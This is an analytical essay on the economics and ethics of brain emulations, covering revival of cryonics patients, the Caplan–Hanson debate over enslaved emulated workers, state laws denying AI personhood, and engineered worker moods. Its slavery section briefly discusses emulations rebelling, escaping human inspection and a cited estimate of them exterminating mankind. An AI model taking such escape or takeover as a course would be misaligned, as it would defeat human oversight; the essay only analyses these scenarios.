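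People who sign up for cryonics are also self-selected, presumably for a strong desire to go on living and a willingness to wake up among strangers. In a 1994 essay, Hanson told readers who hoped to be copied in large numbers to ask themselves how much they value life when it is "hard and alien", whether they learn new skills quickly, and whether they get along with people like themselves. Cryonics customers may well be better prepared than most people for an alien world. But signing up doesn't show that someone learns fast or would get along with their own copies, and some patients are in storage because a relative arranged it.

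### The employer's sum

An employer or investor will run an emulation purely for its labour only if

min(V, A) ≥ C

V is what customers would pay for a year of the emulation's output if no AI could supply it. A is the price at which AI supplies the same output, and C is the cost of running the emulation for the year. Customers won't pay more than the lower of V and A. For someone still in storage, investors must expect to recover the cost of scanning and retraining as well as C, though they can spread the scanning and retraining cost over all the copies they make.

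The figures below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that an emulation costs $1,000 a year to run and that a revived office worker, after retraining, produces half as much as the best available specialist.

| Situation | Price of the specialist's yearly output | Price of the revived worker's yearly output | Revived worker's surplus after running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few copies exist yet | $100,000 | $50,000 | $49,000 |
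| Copies of specialists are plentiful | $1,100 | $550 | −$450 |
| AI matches the specialist for $400 | $400 | $200 | −$800 |

In the first row, almost anyone is worth reviving. If the scan and retraining cost $3 million, ten copies of the office worker would earn that back in just over six years, and a thousand copies in about three weeks, provided they didn't depress the price of their labour. This is the period when Hanson's footnote about cryonics patients makes economic sense.

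It ends when someone copies the specialists. In the second row the price is 10% above running cost, the margin Hanson guessed would be typical. A worker then has to be at least 91% as productive as the specialist just to pay for hardware, even if the revival was free. Offering to work for less doesn't help, because the hardware bill stays the same. Running at half speed doesn't help either, because it halves the output along with the bill. A revived person with rare knowledge, such as a language that has since died out, could still be worth hiring, though one copy might be enough to meet the demand.

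In the third row the specialist loses $600 a year as well, so nobody runs either of them for their labour. Someone already revived for another reason could still take paid work, since any income would reduce what others had to pay towards the running cost.

### AI is arriving first

In his 1994 scenario, Hanson assumed that computers would become powerful enough to run a brain before anyone could write software as intelligent as a human, so human minds would remain essential for much skilled work. He accepted that the era of emulations would end once AI could compete on hardware cost. According to Reason, *The Age of Em* suggests this might happen after only a year or two of calendar time.

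In late 2026 the assumption looks wrong. AI can't yet do every job, but it is far ahead of emulation. Eon Systems' simulated fruit fly can't form a memory, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). AI, meanwhile, has proved theorems that experts had tried for years to prove. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

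Hanson had mathematics in mind as one of the trades for early emulations with crude bodies. But work that needs hardly any body is mostly work with words, numbers and code, which is also what AI does best. Hanson partly anticipated this in 1994. In another footnote, he said that the hardware of the time might already be good enough for a slow AI contract lawyer, the same profession he used as an example to explain why emulations' wages would fall.

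Emulations would also cost more to run than AI. Simple scaling from the Fudan University simulation suggests that one mind at human speed would need between 0.9 and 1.7 million graphics processors, and that simulation left out most of the synapses. Better hardware will reduce the number, but it will also make AI cheaper. An emulation also has to simulate everything a brain does, including functions irrelevant to the job.

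AI still has a long way to go in ordinary workplaces. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026) argues that benchmarks built from work tasks, such as OpenAI's GDPval, are a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but only a small decline in the share of Americans who work or look for work. The economist Steve Hanke argues that AI costs more than hiring people, according to TechSpot's *Economist Steve Hanke says AI won't destroy most jobs* (2026). Expensive computing would help human workers compete with AI, but it wouldn't help emulations, because it would raise their costs too.

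Revived people could find good jobs only if such jobs still existed when emulation arrived, and even the optimistic Asimov Press essay puts emulation a few decades away. For those jobs to last, AI would have to stall for a long time while brain science kept advancing, but the faster brain mapping hoped for in the essay relies on AI.

### What Hanson says now

Hanson used to think that human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He also bet Joshua Fox, at even odds, that emulations would reach human level before other AI. The bet will be settled when human-level machine minds first control more computing power than ordinary humans do. If emulation-based minds control more of that power than other AI does, Hanson wins whatever $3,000 invested in shares is then worth.

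Hanson argued that the human mind is one of the most intricately adapted systems we know, and that the economy has adapted to it in turn, so copying all that detail should be cheaper than inventing a substitute. This was reasonable when the alternative was to program a mind by hand. But developers have since transferred much of that detail by training AI on enormous amounts of human writing. Hanson now says in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that AIs are inheriting nearly everything about human culture that they can.

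In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, an undated post written after the book, Hanson raised his estimate that the book would be a useful guide to the future from at least 5% to 80%. He argued that old technologies often survive beside new ones, as walking and wooden buildings have. Human brains lose work to computers partly because they are stuck with biological hardware. Emulation would remove that handicap, so emulations might win back many tasks that humans had lost. Hanson thought the scenario would still be fairly relevant if emulations earned only 10% of world income. He considered it "crazy" to expect one team to find a few insights that let a single system do almost every mental task better than all its rivals.

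Progress has come from several companies, so he was partly right about that. But he had pictured AI as a varied collection of tools, each good at certain tasks, which would leave plenty of gaps for emulations to fill. Today one general model can draft a contract, write a program and prove a theorem, so the gaps are harder to find.

Forecasters thought Hanson was unlikely to win even before the latest advances. Around September 2024, 71 people on the forecasting site Metaculus collectively gave him a 3% chance of winning a separate bet, that emulations would come before AI that isn't based on brains. Barnett had posted the question, titled *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. The page also listed another of Hanson's bets, that OpenAI's GPT models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, at 1%.

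Hanson presented the emulation scenario again at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico in 2026. But his *AI is Acceleration* (2026) makes the wage argument mainly about AI and mentions emulations only in brackets. When AIs can replace almost all human labour, he writes, human wages should fall to the subsistence level of AIs, which is well below what humans need. The economic argument still works in this form, but the low-paid worker may be an AI that was never a copy of a person.

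### What demand could be left

Some work might go to emulations because they are human. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers the hope that emulations could provide a large supply of trusted human thinking during the dangerous period when AI overtakes people. A copy of a trusted person should want roughly what that person wants, whereas engineers can't yet be sure what an AI wants. Employers would choose copies of people they already knew and trusted, probably people who were still alive.

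The same memo mentions a longer-term use for emulations, as a "ground-truth" for human values. This might be the one job where a revived person benefits from being ordinary. A few hundred star workers, and copies selected for enjoying hard lives, would be a very poor sample of what humans care about. People preserved before that selection would be a better sample, although cryonics customers aren't typical of humanity either.

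Customers may also insist on a human for certain jobs. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* argues that humans would keep an advantage in some of them even after transformative AI has spread everywhere. An emulation could have this advantage only if customers accepted it as human. They might accept an emulation as a priest, but probably not as a masseur.

### Other reasons to revive someone

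A revived person is more likely to owe their return to family, an old contract, researchers or plain curiosity than to an employer.

Relatives would want the person back for their own sake, so they have little reason to make them work or to run a thousand copies. But someone has to pay for the hardware every year, and a person with no income would depend on their family's goodwill and money. After a century in storage, their closest living relatives might be great-grandchildren who had never met them. Hanson's *We Agree*, a post in favour of cryonics, advises people to sign up with their loved ones, so some of the people who care about a patient may be in storage too.

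The post also says that frozen people could easily pay for their own revival by investing. If a trust earned 5% a year after inflation (another invented figure), $20,000 would cover a running cost of $1,000 a year indefinitely. According to Reason, Hanson's emulations can retire on their investments by running very slowly, which is cheaper. At a tenth of human speed, $2,000 might be enough, though the outside world would seem to move ten times faster. Someone with such a fund would never need to find an employer. The main weakness is that strangers will have to carry out the contract long after the customer could complain. A trustee who collects a yearly fee for managing the money earns more the longer the patient stays frozen. And if the contract covers only the revival, the person will have to pay for hardware from the first day.

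Researchers would have two different uses for revived people. Those developing emulation need brains to practise on, which is why Hanson's footnote asks for permission to experiment. They would run a model, stop it when something went wrong, adjust it and start again from the same scan. If early models go crazy, as Hanson expects, the first patients could go through many bad awakenings before a good one, and might never have a good one. Historians would want a witness to the past, so they would have good reason to keep the person comfortable and leave their memories alone, at least while the interviews lasted.

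Curiosity is the least dependable motive because it wears off. When Hanson wrote his post, about a thousand people had signed up for cryonics and only about a hundred had been frozen, so each would be rare. He acknowledged that people in the future might not want to revive everyone if there were too many. More patients would make storage cheaper and give each person a better chance of waking among friends, but each would be less interesting to strangers. Even very curious people might need only one copy of one person. A museum that wanted a guide to the 2020s could save a copy of a revived person on their first morning and restart it from that point for every group of visitors.

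## Would emulated workers be free, in debt or owned?

The money an emulation earns could go to the emulation, which would then pay for its own hardware, to a lender, or to a company that owns the file. In the summer of 2016, Caplan and Hanson argued on their blogs about which of these would be normal. Caplan expects most emulations to be slaves in effect, while Hanson expects slavery in a few parts of the economy and debt or ordinary employment elsewhere. They disagree mainly about whether fear makes skilled people work better, and the history of slavery supports Hanson less than he thought.

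### Caplan's five steps

In his review of *The Age of Em*, Caplan asked why employers who could copy anyone wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Hanson had written that poor emulations need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sudden death, and Caplan asked why owners wouldn't threaten them with these. He argued that employers today rarely hurt their workers because the workers would quit.

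Hanson pressed him for a proper argument, and in July Caplan set one out in five steps:

1. Most people won't see emulations as human, so the law won't either.
2. Humans will at first control which brains they copy and what situation each copy wakes up in. Without moral or legal barriers they will follow their own interests, and slavery will be one of the options.
3. Those barriers aside, an owner has only one selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves, which is not knowing how much they can do.
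4. Copying removes that ignorance. The owner makes a few dozen copies, gives them life-or-death reasons to excel, and sees what they achieve. Every later copy must then match that performance or suffer horrible pain.
5. Human control will last. Kinder treatment gets more expensive as the number of emulations grows, and workers whom owners have chosen for docility, like farm animals, are unlikely to organise a rebellion.

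The third and fourth steps rest on a point about quotas that Caplan had made in June. If an owner demands as much work as only the best tenth of his slaves can do, and executes everyone who falls short, he has to kill 90% of them. Past owners couldn't reliably tell laziness from inability, so harsh quotas destroyed valuable workers, and owners mixed threats with rewards. An owner of an emulated mind could use test copies to find out exactly how much that mind can do, and set the quota there.

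Hanson thought the best comparison for emulations was the few hundred most productive people alive today, and asked who believes that torture would make them more productive in the long run. Caplan replied that he believed it would, if they weren't free to quit. His main example was the Soviet nuclear programme, whose top scientists produced a bomb quickly while fearing execution if they failed. Hanson objected that slaves under Stalin and Hitler were not known for their productivity. Caplan agreed, but said the camps existed to crush enemies, not to maximise output.

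The Soviet example shows that people can do difficult science while afraid, but not that fear helped, since nobody knows how fast the same physicists would have worked as well-paid volunteers. American physicists had built a bomb four years earlier without the threat of execution.

Much of Hanson's book depends on whether he or Caplan is right. According to *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and Caplan declared them 80% wrong. Hanson counted 63% from Caplan's list, and half of that came from Caplan's assumption that emulations would be too robot-like to form friendships, disagree or make excuses.

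### Four ways to own someone's work

Hanson read about the economics of slavery and replied with *The Future of Slavery*. He first distinguishes three things that a slave owner controls: the slave's pain, actions and income. Owners have combined these forms of control in different ways.

| Arrangement | What the worker controls | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Almost nothing. The owner threatens pain and often inflicts it | Galleys, silver mines, cotton fields |
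| Mixed control | Many details of the work, and some leftover income or status. Pain is rare | Domestic slaves, complex jobs, slaves with good chances of escape or sabotage |
| Debt | Job, home and daily life, in return for fixed payments or a share of income | Sharecropping, slaves in southern US cities |
| Ransom | Everything, once the worker or the worker's associates have bought the rights back, often with a loan | Slaves who purchased their freedom |

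Hanson thinks full control is the main reason to dislike slavery. He sees the other arrangements as much more like deals that free people make, and he doesn't strongly object to them when people choose them. In an ordinary job, the worker sells a kind of mixed control for a short time. The harder it is to change jobs, the closer the worker is to being a slave. To change jobs, an emulation may need its file moved to someone else's hardware, and its current employer might refuse to send the file.

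Full control suits work that an overseer can measure. He can weigh a basket of cotton without knowing much about picking it, but to judge a contract he needs to know nearly as much law as the person who drafted it. A resentful lawyer could leave a flaw that nobody notices for years. The problems Hanson lists include monitoring, sabotage, lost motivation and the worker's better knowledge of the job. He argues that owners allowed slaves in complex jobs more freedom because those slaves then worked better.

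Caplan explains the same history differently. He says owners treated domestic slaves better because they felt more sympathy for people they saw every day, and treated artisans and city slaves better because they couldn't tell how productive those slaves were. Both explanations fit the fact that skilled slaves were better off, but they have opposite implications for emulations. If owners' ignorance protected the artisans, emulations would lose that protection, because their owners could measure productivity with test copies. If artisans did better work when they had some freedom, owners could learn that from test copies too.

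### What the historical figures support

Hanson bases his argument on the rarity of slavery. He writes that slaves made up about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South, that foragers had none, and that about 0.3% of people are slaves today. Most slaves were captives in war, and their numbers usually fell until the next war, because interest rates were too high to justify raising children for their labour.

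The figure for the South is badly wrong. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) pointed out that slaves made up at least 25% of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. So slaves can supply most of a region's labour in a commercial economy if the main crop suits slavery.

Hanson had wondered why southern owners didn't turn their slaves into debtors. He suggested that credit markets had failed or, more plausibly, that full control was especially productive on plantations. Bradley Hansen also questioned the first explanation, because the South had well-developed credit markets, which people used to buy slaves. That leaves the second explanation, and it weakens one of Hanson's hopes. He lists better credit among the trends that should discourage slavery in an economy of emulations, but cheap loans can help owners buy workers as well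 as help workers buy their freedom.

Stronger trends support Hanson's view: jobs keep getting more complex, automation takes over the routine ones, and states are stronger and fight fewer wars. He acknowledges, on the other side, that emulations would be easier to monitor and to keep from escaping. He also concedes that full control would probably still suit some jobs if the law allowed it, and that copies of one productive slave could then fill them all. But he thinks debt would be enough for most jobs, because slavery hurts motivation. He adds that an emulation who runs short of money can run more slowly and stay free, an option that poor people in the past didn't have.

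Low wages can also trap a worker in debt. Suppose, using invented figures, that a worker costs $1,000 a year to run and has $10 left over. At 5% interest, it can never pay off a debt of more than $200, because the interest alone is over $10 a year. A wage that includes a share of training costs is meant to repay the loan for that training, but a month without work could push the debt past that limit permanently. Most of the people whom Hanson counts as slaves today are in debt bondage.

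### Does slavery pay when wages are near subsistence?

In the io9 interview, Hanson said that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence, and that high wages tempted slavers in the past. An owner gains by taking what a free worker would have had left after living costs, which is almost nothing when wages are that low.

A reader of *The Future of Slavery* added that guarding a slave could easily use up what was left. The owner's yearly profit on each worker is

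R(1 + g) − C − M

R is what a free worker's output sells for, and g is the proportion by which coercion raises or lowers that output. C is the running cost and M is the cost of monitoring and enforcement. In the table, C is $1,000 and M is 2% of that, or $20.

| Free worker's surplus over running cost | Effect of coercion on output | Owner's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | −$10 |
| 10% | None | $80 |
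| 10% | 10% lower | −$30 |
| 1% | 5% higher | $40.50 |

In the first row, which is Hanson's case, the owner takes $10 from the worker but spends $20 guarding the worker, and would earn more by renting the hardware to a free emulation. The second row uses a 10% surplus, Hanson's own guess at what would be typical, and slavery is then profitable unless it lowers output by more than about 7%.

The last row is more worrying. With a surplus of 1%, coercion only has to raise output by about 1% to pay for the guard. Low wages make it unprofitable to take a worker's pay, but an owner can still profit by getting more work out of the same hardware. If Caplan is right that fear makes workers more productive, owners could cut their prices until free workers could no longer pay for their own hardware. If Hanson is right that fear makes them less productive, free workers could undercut the owners. Near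 subsistence, a productivity difference of a few per cent would decide whether the workforce was mostly free or mostly enslaved. The same reader noted that an equally small preference among customers, who might pay $101 for free labour and $100 for slave labour, would favour the free workers.

Hanson's argument against slavery also doesn't apply to the early years, before copying has brought wages down. An owner who can take a surplus of $49,000 a year, as in the earlier example of the revived office worker, can afford plenty of guards. People will be writing the first laws and contracts during those years, and owners making that much money would have strong reason to defend them.

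Hanson argues that the first people scanned have some protection in this period because the scans destroy the brain. Volunteers with good careers won't agree to that unless they expect decent treatment, so the first people scanned will either trust the terms or, as he puts it in *Caplan Debate Status*, be killed against their will. This argument doesn't cover preserved patients, who are already legally dead and can't turn down a bad offer. Any terms they signed came from a company that may no longer exist.

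### Threats that an owner has to test only once

The reader who put the cost of guarding a slave at $20 a year also described a cheaper method. An owner could raise one emulation in an extremely punishing environment, then copy it and only pretend that the punishments will continue. Every copy would remember the punishment and be unable to find out that it had stopped. If the first stage costs $1 million and the owner makes a million copies, intimidating each one costs $1, so even a surplus of $10 per copy leaves a profit of $9.

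The trick works best with workers who exist for one task. They all start from the same saved state and do similar work, so one test predicts well how the others will behave, and they end before they have time to become suspicious or plan anything. Hanson told io9 that most emulated workers would be short-lived copies, since these need no hardware for rest. His own forecast is therefore unusually favourable to Caplan's fourth step.

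Longer careers are much harder to control. In a comment on the post where Caplan listed his steps, Peter McCluskey said that owners would know their workers' abilities only if tasks stayed fairly uniform over long stretches of the workers' own time. If a human owner checked on them once a day, ordinary emulations would live three or four years between inspections, about the length of the longest sea voyages of past centuries. Top managers, who run much faster, would do thousands of years of work. A company that waited for its human owner to approve decisions would lose to one whose managers could act on their own. McCluskey also wondered what would stop emulations from founding their own companies and getting rich before any human could react.

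An owner could pause the workers between inspections, but would then lose the speed that made them valuable. AI could watch them at their own speed, which is a more realistic option now than it was in 2016. It could catch a worker who was idle or trying to escape. Judging whether a manager's strategy was sensible would be harder, and if AI could do that well, the owner might not need the manager.

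Some owners may want control more than profit. Hanson, in *My Caplan Turing Test*, suggested that a passion for domination might lead humans to force emulations into extreme docility even if they produced less. He had quickly dismissed one such motive in the past, writing that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies in the South. Bradley Hansen replied that as many as 10% of former slaves interviewed by African Americans said their father was white, and that even the lower figure could involve a large share of slave owners. Near-subsistence wages don't discourage such owners, because they aren't keeping slaves for the money. The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, illustrates how routine the abuse could become. In it, technicians follow standard procedures to make each new copy of one scanned graduate student cooperate.

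### Would docile workers be any good?

Caplan's fifth step needs workers who are both brilliant and submissive. Caplan says docile slaves are more profitable because the owner spends less on frightening them, and he notes that American owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this purpose. Hanson replied that docility would be that valuable only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, and that it seems a poor fit for work that takes initiative, careful thought or the ability to inspire others. An owner would have to accept either rebellions or dull workers, and free workers would have the advantage in both cases.

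The evidence on docility is thin. Hanson found no data on it among slaves. He reports that in personality research it is associated mainly with neuroticism, to a lesser degree with agreeableness, and with low openness to experience, and that of these only agreeableness suggests higher productivity in most jobs today. He also reports that buyers in the South paid more for slaves with a guarantee against running away, so they valued at least that much obedience. They paid extra for artisan skills too, so they evidently thought the two were compatible.

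The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a less violent version in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, he suggests that artificial minds might live much like slaves without being slaves, because someone had selected them for liking that life. In the discussion below the notes, one reader called it fanciful to search for people who would donate all their pay to an employer. Hanson added that with wages near subsistence there would be little to donate, and that most people in history were poor without living like slaves. Another reader thought it would be easy to find people willing to be copied, since some egoists don't identify with their copies and would sign almost anything on their behalf.

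Hanson is right that low pay isn't slavery, but a contented worker can still be a slave if nobody would let it leave after it changed its mind. Bostrom's workers might never want to leave, and then an owner could grant them full legal freedom without losing anything. Refusing would suggest that the owner wasn't entirely sure the workers selected would always want to stay.

Caplan and Hanson disagreed most about rebellion. In his June review, Caplan argued that an uprising was likely if, as Hanson envisions, emulations are human-like and live through millennia in a single calendar year. He calculated that even a 0.5% chance per generation of seizing humanity's wealth would add up to about a 40% chance over that year, which implies roughly a hundred generations. Caplan himself isn't worried, because he expects the workers to be docile. After their public debate that October, Caplan (2016) reported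 that Hanson had given a 30% chance of emulations exterminating mankind within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%. Even as an upper limit, 30% is hard to reconcile with the idea that owners would have nothing to fear from their workers.

### Stolen minds

Enslaving a single worker pays best when the worker is a stolen copy. Hanson warned in the io9 interview that someone who stole a copy could torture it for its secrets or put it to work in competition with the original. Even a credible threat to steal and torture a copy would give power to whoever made it. He therefore expects most emulations to guard their files carefully.

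A thief's profit from a stolen copy depends on the copy's skill. In the earlier wage example, with hardware at $1,000 a year, the common job paid $1,100 and the rare job $6,050, mostly because of training costs. A thief doesn't pay for training, so after hardware but before guarding costs, a stolen copy would earn the thief $100 a year in the common job and $5,050 in the rare one. Near-subsistence wages therefore give workers with rare and expensive skills little protection against theft.

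Hanson also expects some emulations to offer themselves as "open source", free for anyone to copy and ready to do any task. A thief would then gain little by stealing the same skill from someone else. Most revived people would not be worth stealing for their labor, but their secrets could still be valuable, and patients can't protect those secrets while in storage.

### What present law would make of an emulation

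The scanned volunteer or preserved patient is legally dead, and the emulation is a program on somebody's machine. The law would probably treat the emulation as property unless a legislature or court decided otherwise. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes the dominant theory among legal scholars, which is that a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties. Corporations and ships already qualify. That theory allows a state to add emulations, but several American states have been moving the other way.

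The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states where legislators have introduced or passed laws denying AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. None of the laws has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review, and none distinguishes today's AI from later systems. Their wording could cover an emulation, although their sponsors were not thinking about uploaded humans. The Oklahoma sponsor told Public Radio Tulsa, in *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), that AI should have no more rights than a hammer and that companies must not be able to blame it for their accidents. Tennessee House Republicans gave their reasons in the title of *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

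| State | Status | What the text excludes | Would it reach an emulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Artificial intelligence, inanimate objects | Arguable |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Artificial intelligence, inanimate objects | Arguable |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Artificial intelligence, inanimate objects | Probably |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Any software program, computer hardware or machine | Yes, on its plain words |
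| Ohio | In a House committee in April 2026 | Any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions | Yes, on its plain words |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House, not law at its last recorded action in April 2026 | AI systems, inanimate objects | Arguable |

Tennessee's law is the simplest. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, "person" in the state's code no longer includes a software program, and an emulation is by definition a software program. An emulation's lawyers could argue that legislators meant only chatbots and robot executives, but that would contradict the ordinary meaning of the words.

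The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts, lawmakers and local governments from granting personhood to AI or recognising it. The bill's sponsor, whom Liebman quotes, wanted personhood to mean a human being "and that's it". The law does not define AI, so an emulation could argue that its intelligence is human and only the machine running it is artificial. It would have more trouble claiming to be a human being, which the law defines as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. A court might still find that it fits none of the eleven forbidden categories, since the last one, a catch-all for nonhuman members of any "taxonomic domain", is about living things. The ban would then not apply, but the court would still need some other reason to recognise the emulation as a person.

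North Dakota's law is weaker. *House Bill No. 1361* excludes AI and inanimate objects from the general definition of "person", but Liebman explains that legislators removed an outright ban on granting them personhood before passing the bill.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would have the harshest consequences for a revived person. It would declare every AI system nonsentient for all legal purposes. An emulation could not marry, own property or serve as a company director. Its assets would belong to whoever developed, deployed or operated it, so someone who had saved for decades to pay for their own revival might lose the money to the company that revived them. The bill also defines an "owner" to include anyone who controls or operates the system. This definition is meant to make that party liable for harm, but read literally, it would also count a thief as an owner of a stolen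 copy.

These laws could change long before anyone emulates a human. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, is challenging Utah's law in court. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026. The federal Constitution bans slavery and involuntary servitude, except as punishment for a crime, and no state definition can override it. Before applying that ban, a court would have to accept that an emulation is the sort of being that can be enslaved.

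Some arguments against AI personhood wouldn't apply to emulations. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, but an emulation would reproduce the architecture of a human brain, at least in software. The paper also objects that advanced AI systems resemble swarms. This objection is harder to answer for an emulation with a million copies.

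The laws are some evidence for Caplan's first step. He predicted in 2016 that people would treat emulations worse than animals, more like characters in a video game, and Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2. But the sponsor told Public Radio Tulsa that he was partly reacting to stories of people trying to marry their AI companions. Some people do feel sympathy for software, and they would presumably feel more for an emulation that remembered its childhood and could call its grandchildren. The votes suggest that sympathy may take a long time to produce legal rights.

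Even a legislature sympathetic to emulated minds would have to decide what rights to give copies. If each copy had a vote, a rich person could win an election by making enough of them. A reader of *Superintelligence 18* proposed treating all copies of one person as a single citizen, with a fixed number of votes, a basic income and a duty to support every member. The group would govern itself and could delete members it couldn't afford. Another reader asked how the law could then protect a copy from abuse, since other members of the group could use their legal power to delete it as a threat.

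## Would constant work feel good or bad to an emulation?

Constant work could feel wonderful or dreadful to an emulation, because engineers could probably adjust its mood directly. An employer facing tough competition would have to pick whichever mood got the most work done. Nobody knows which mood that is, and studies of human workers conflict.

### Who would choose the mood

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns readers not to assume that emulated workers would be miserable just because most people would be if they had to work all the time and never saw their families again. He thinks how people feel now is somewhat more relevant. In worldwide surveys, most people call themselves "quite happy" or "very happy", and the average is 3.1 on a scale of 1 to 4. In surveys of how often people have recently had various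 good and bad feelings, the balance is about 0.52 on a scale of −1 to 1, where 0 would be an even mix. People in richer countries are modestly happier.

These figures describe life in general, although Bostrom introduces them as a guide to working hours. *Just how miserable is work?* (Biskup, Kaplan and colleagues, 2019) combined 59 studies that recorded people's feelings on working days. People had as many positive feelings at work as away from it. Their negative feelings were slightly stronger at work, by 0.22 of a standard deviation, about the difference between watching TV and playing board games. But in a phone study the paper cites, with about 1.5 million reports from 20,000 people, work ranked second to last for happiness among 39 activities, ahead only of being ill in bed. Both results can be right, since a ranking doesn't show how big the gaps between activities are.

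Bostrom doubts that we can learn much about emulations from any such figures. The digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery would make it easy to change how good or bad an emulation feels, so it could feel marvellous or wretched whatever its job or surroundings. He therefore thinks it largely beside the point whether emulations would work harder than people do, or be spared aches, hunger and bad smells. In the lightly regulated economy he is analysing, the owners of capital would choose whichever feelings make emulations most productive in each job, because they want the highest return on their workers.

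This would require engineers to change moods in a brain they don't fully understand. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in a review of *The Age of Em*, doesn't expect that to be hard, and compares it to changing the background colour of a web page without knowing the code. Psychiatric drugs already change moods without a full understanding of the brain, and in an emulation engineers could apply the drugs' effects to one small region of the brain and ignore side effects on the body.

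Employers could also have cheerful workers by copying an emulation when it is in a good mood. Alexander describes an emulation that spends every day on holiday. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of leisure and starts the day cheerful, yet 99.9% of the company's emulations are at work. Shorter jobs could avoid tiredness almost completely. According to Hanson's book, which Alexander quotes, human mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by 1% for each minute of rest. A copy that starts rested and exists for an hour would finish only about 6% below its best. An economy could therefore work around the clock without any worker feeling exhausted.

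Bostrom considers one argument that emulations would be happy. If people in most times, places and occupations have been at least moderately happy, perhaps that level of happiness helps human minds function, and it might help similar minds in future. But he points out that a mood that suited hunter-gatherers on the savanna needn't suit modified minds in virtual offices. He also suggests that people may be more cheerful than their work requires. Cheerfulness is a sign that a person is healthy, well liked and confident about the future, so it would have made people more popular. Evolution could then have raised human moods above the most efficient level, and an owner who didn't care whether emulations were popular could lower their moods again.

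He doesn't predict which mood would prevail. If the best state for most jobs is "joyful eagerness", the emulation economy could be close to paradise. But joyful people may be prone to fanciful ideas that employers don't want, and the most productive worker may be a sullen or anxious one who thinks only about finishing the job without mistakes. For the worst case, he imagines someone running as fast as they can on a steep treadmill, with no break until they die in 49 years. He would like such workers to have a way out.

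### Do happier people get more done?

The cleanest evidence that happiness raises output comes from a laboratory. In the first experiment of *Happiness and Productivity*, researchers cheered up a randomly chosen group and then paid everyone per piece of work completed. The cheerful group produced 12% more, with no difference in quality. A second experiment, which looked at people who had recently suffered a bereavement or an illness in the family, found the same link between happiness and output.

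Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2022) found an effect of the same size in a field study, *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* They followed 1,793 telesales workers at BT, a British telecoms company, who rated their happiness each week from 0 to 10. Because good sales can also cheer people up, the researchers used changes in mood caused by the weather. Some of the 11 call centres were glass towers and others were warehouses with almost no windows, and gloomy weather lowered the mood of workers who could see it. All the centres took calls from the whole country, so most customers were somewhere else. The researchers estimate that one extra point of happiness leads to about three more sales a week, or 12% more than the average of 25.

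That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from fewer than one extra sale to six. A typical swing in visible weather moved happiness by only 0.2 points, so the figure for a whole point is an extrapolation. Directly comparing each worker's happier and less happy weeks gives an increase of 1.4% per point. Bellet and colleagues argue that this comparison understates the effect, but the ninefold gap is a reason to suspect that 12% is too high.

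Happier workers in the study mostly turned more of their calls into sales, especially when they were selling bundles or persuading customers to renew a contract. They didn't work longer or take fewer breaks. Happiness made almost no difference in routine order-taking. An owner who read the study could reasonably try to keep emulated negotiators happy but ignore the happiness of emulations doing routine work.

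A similar American study, *Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity* (Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite. It covered 2,720 workers in nine call centres belonging to one retailer. Workers could report their mood each day on a five-point scale from "frustrated" to "unstoppable", and the researchers used rain and local sports teams' results as outside influences on mood. One step up the scale reduced calls by 1.07 an hour, about 15% of the average, because workers in a good mood spent more time off the phone. Customer satisfaction did not change. This estimate extrapolates even further than the British one, since rain lowered mood by less than 0.04 points.

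How the companies paid their workers may explain the difference. Most of the American workers earned a fixed wage, and the harmful effect of a good mood was concentrated among them. A good mood seemed to help the few who earned mainly commission. Coviello and colleagues suggest that fixed-wage workers work harder in a bad mood because they dwell on the worst that could happen, which for them is losing the job. Consistent with this, good moods reduced calls only among newer employees, who presumably worry most about dismissal. The researchers couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that cheerful people chat more.

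If fear is the reason, the result is worrying for emulations, who could lose much more than a job. Coviello and colleagues also say that no firm should use their findings as a reason to make its workers miserable, partly because the workers would leave, but an emulation that somebody owned could not leave.

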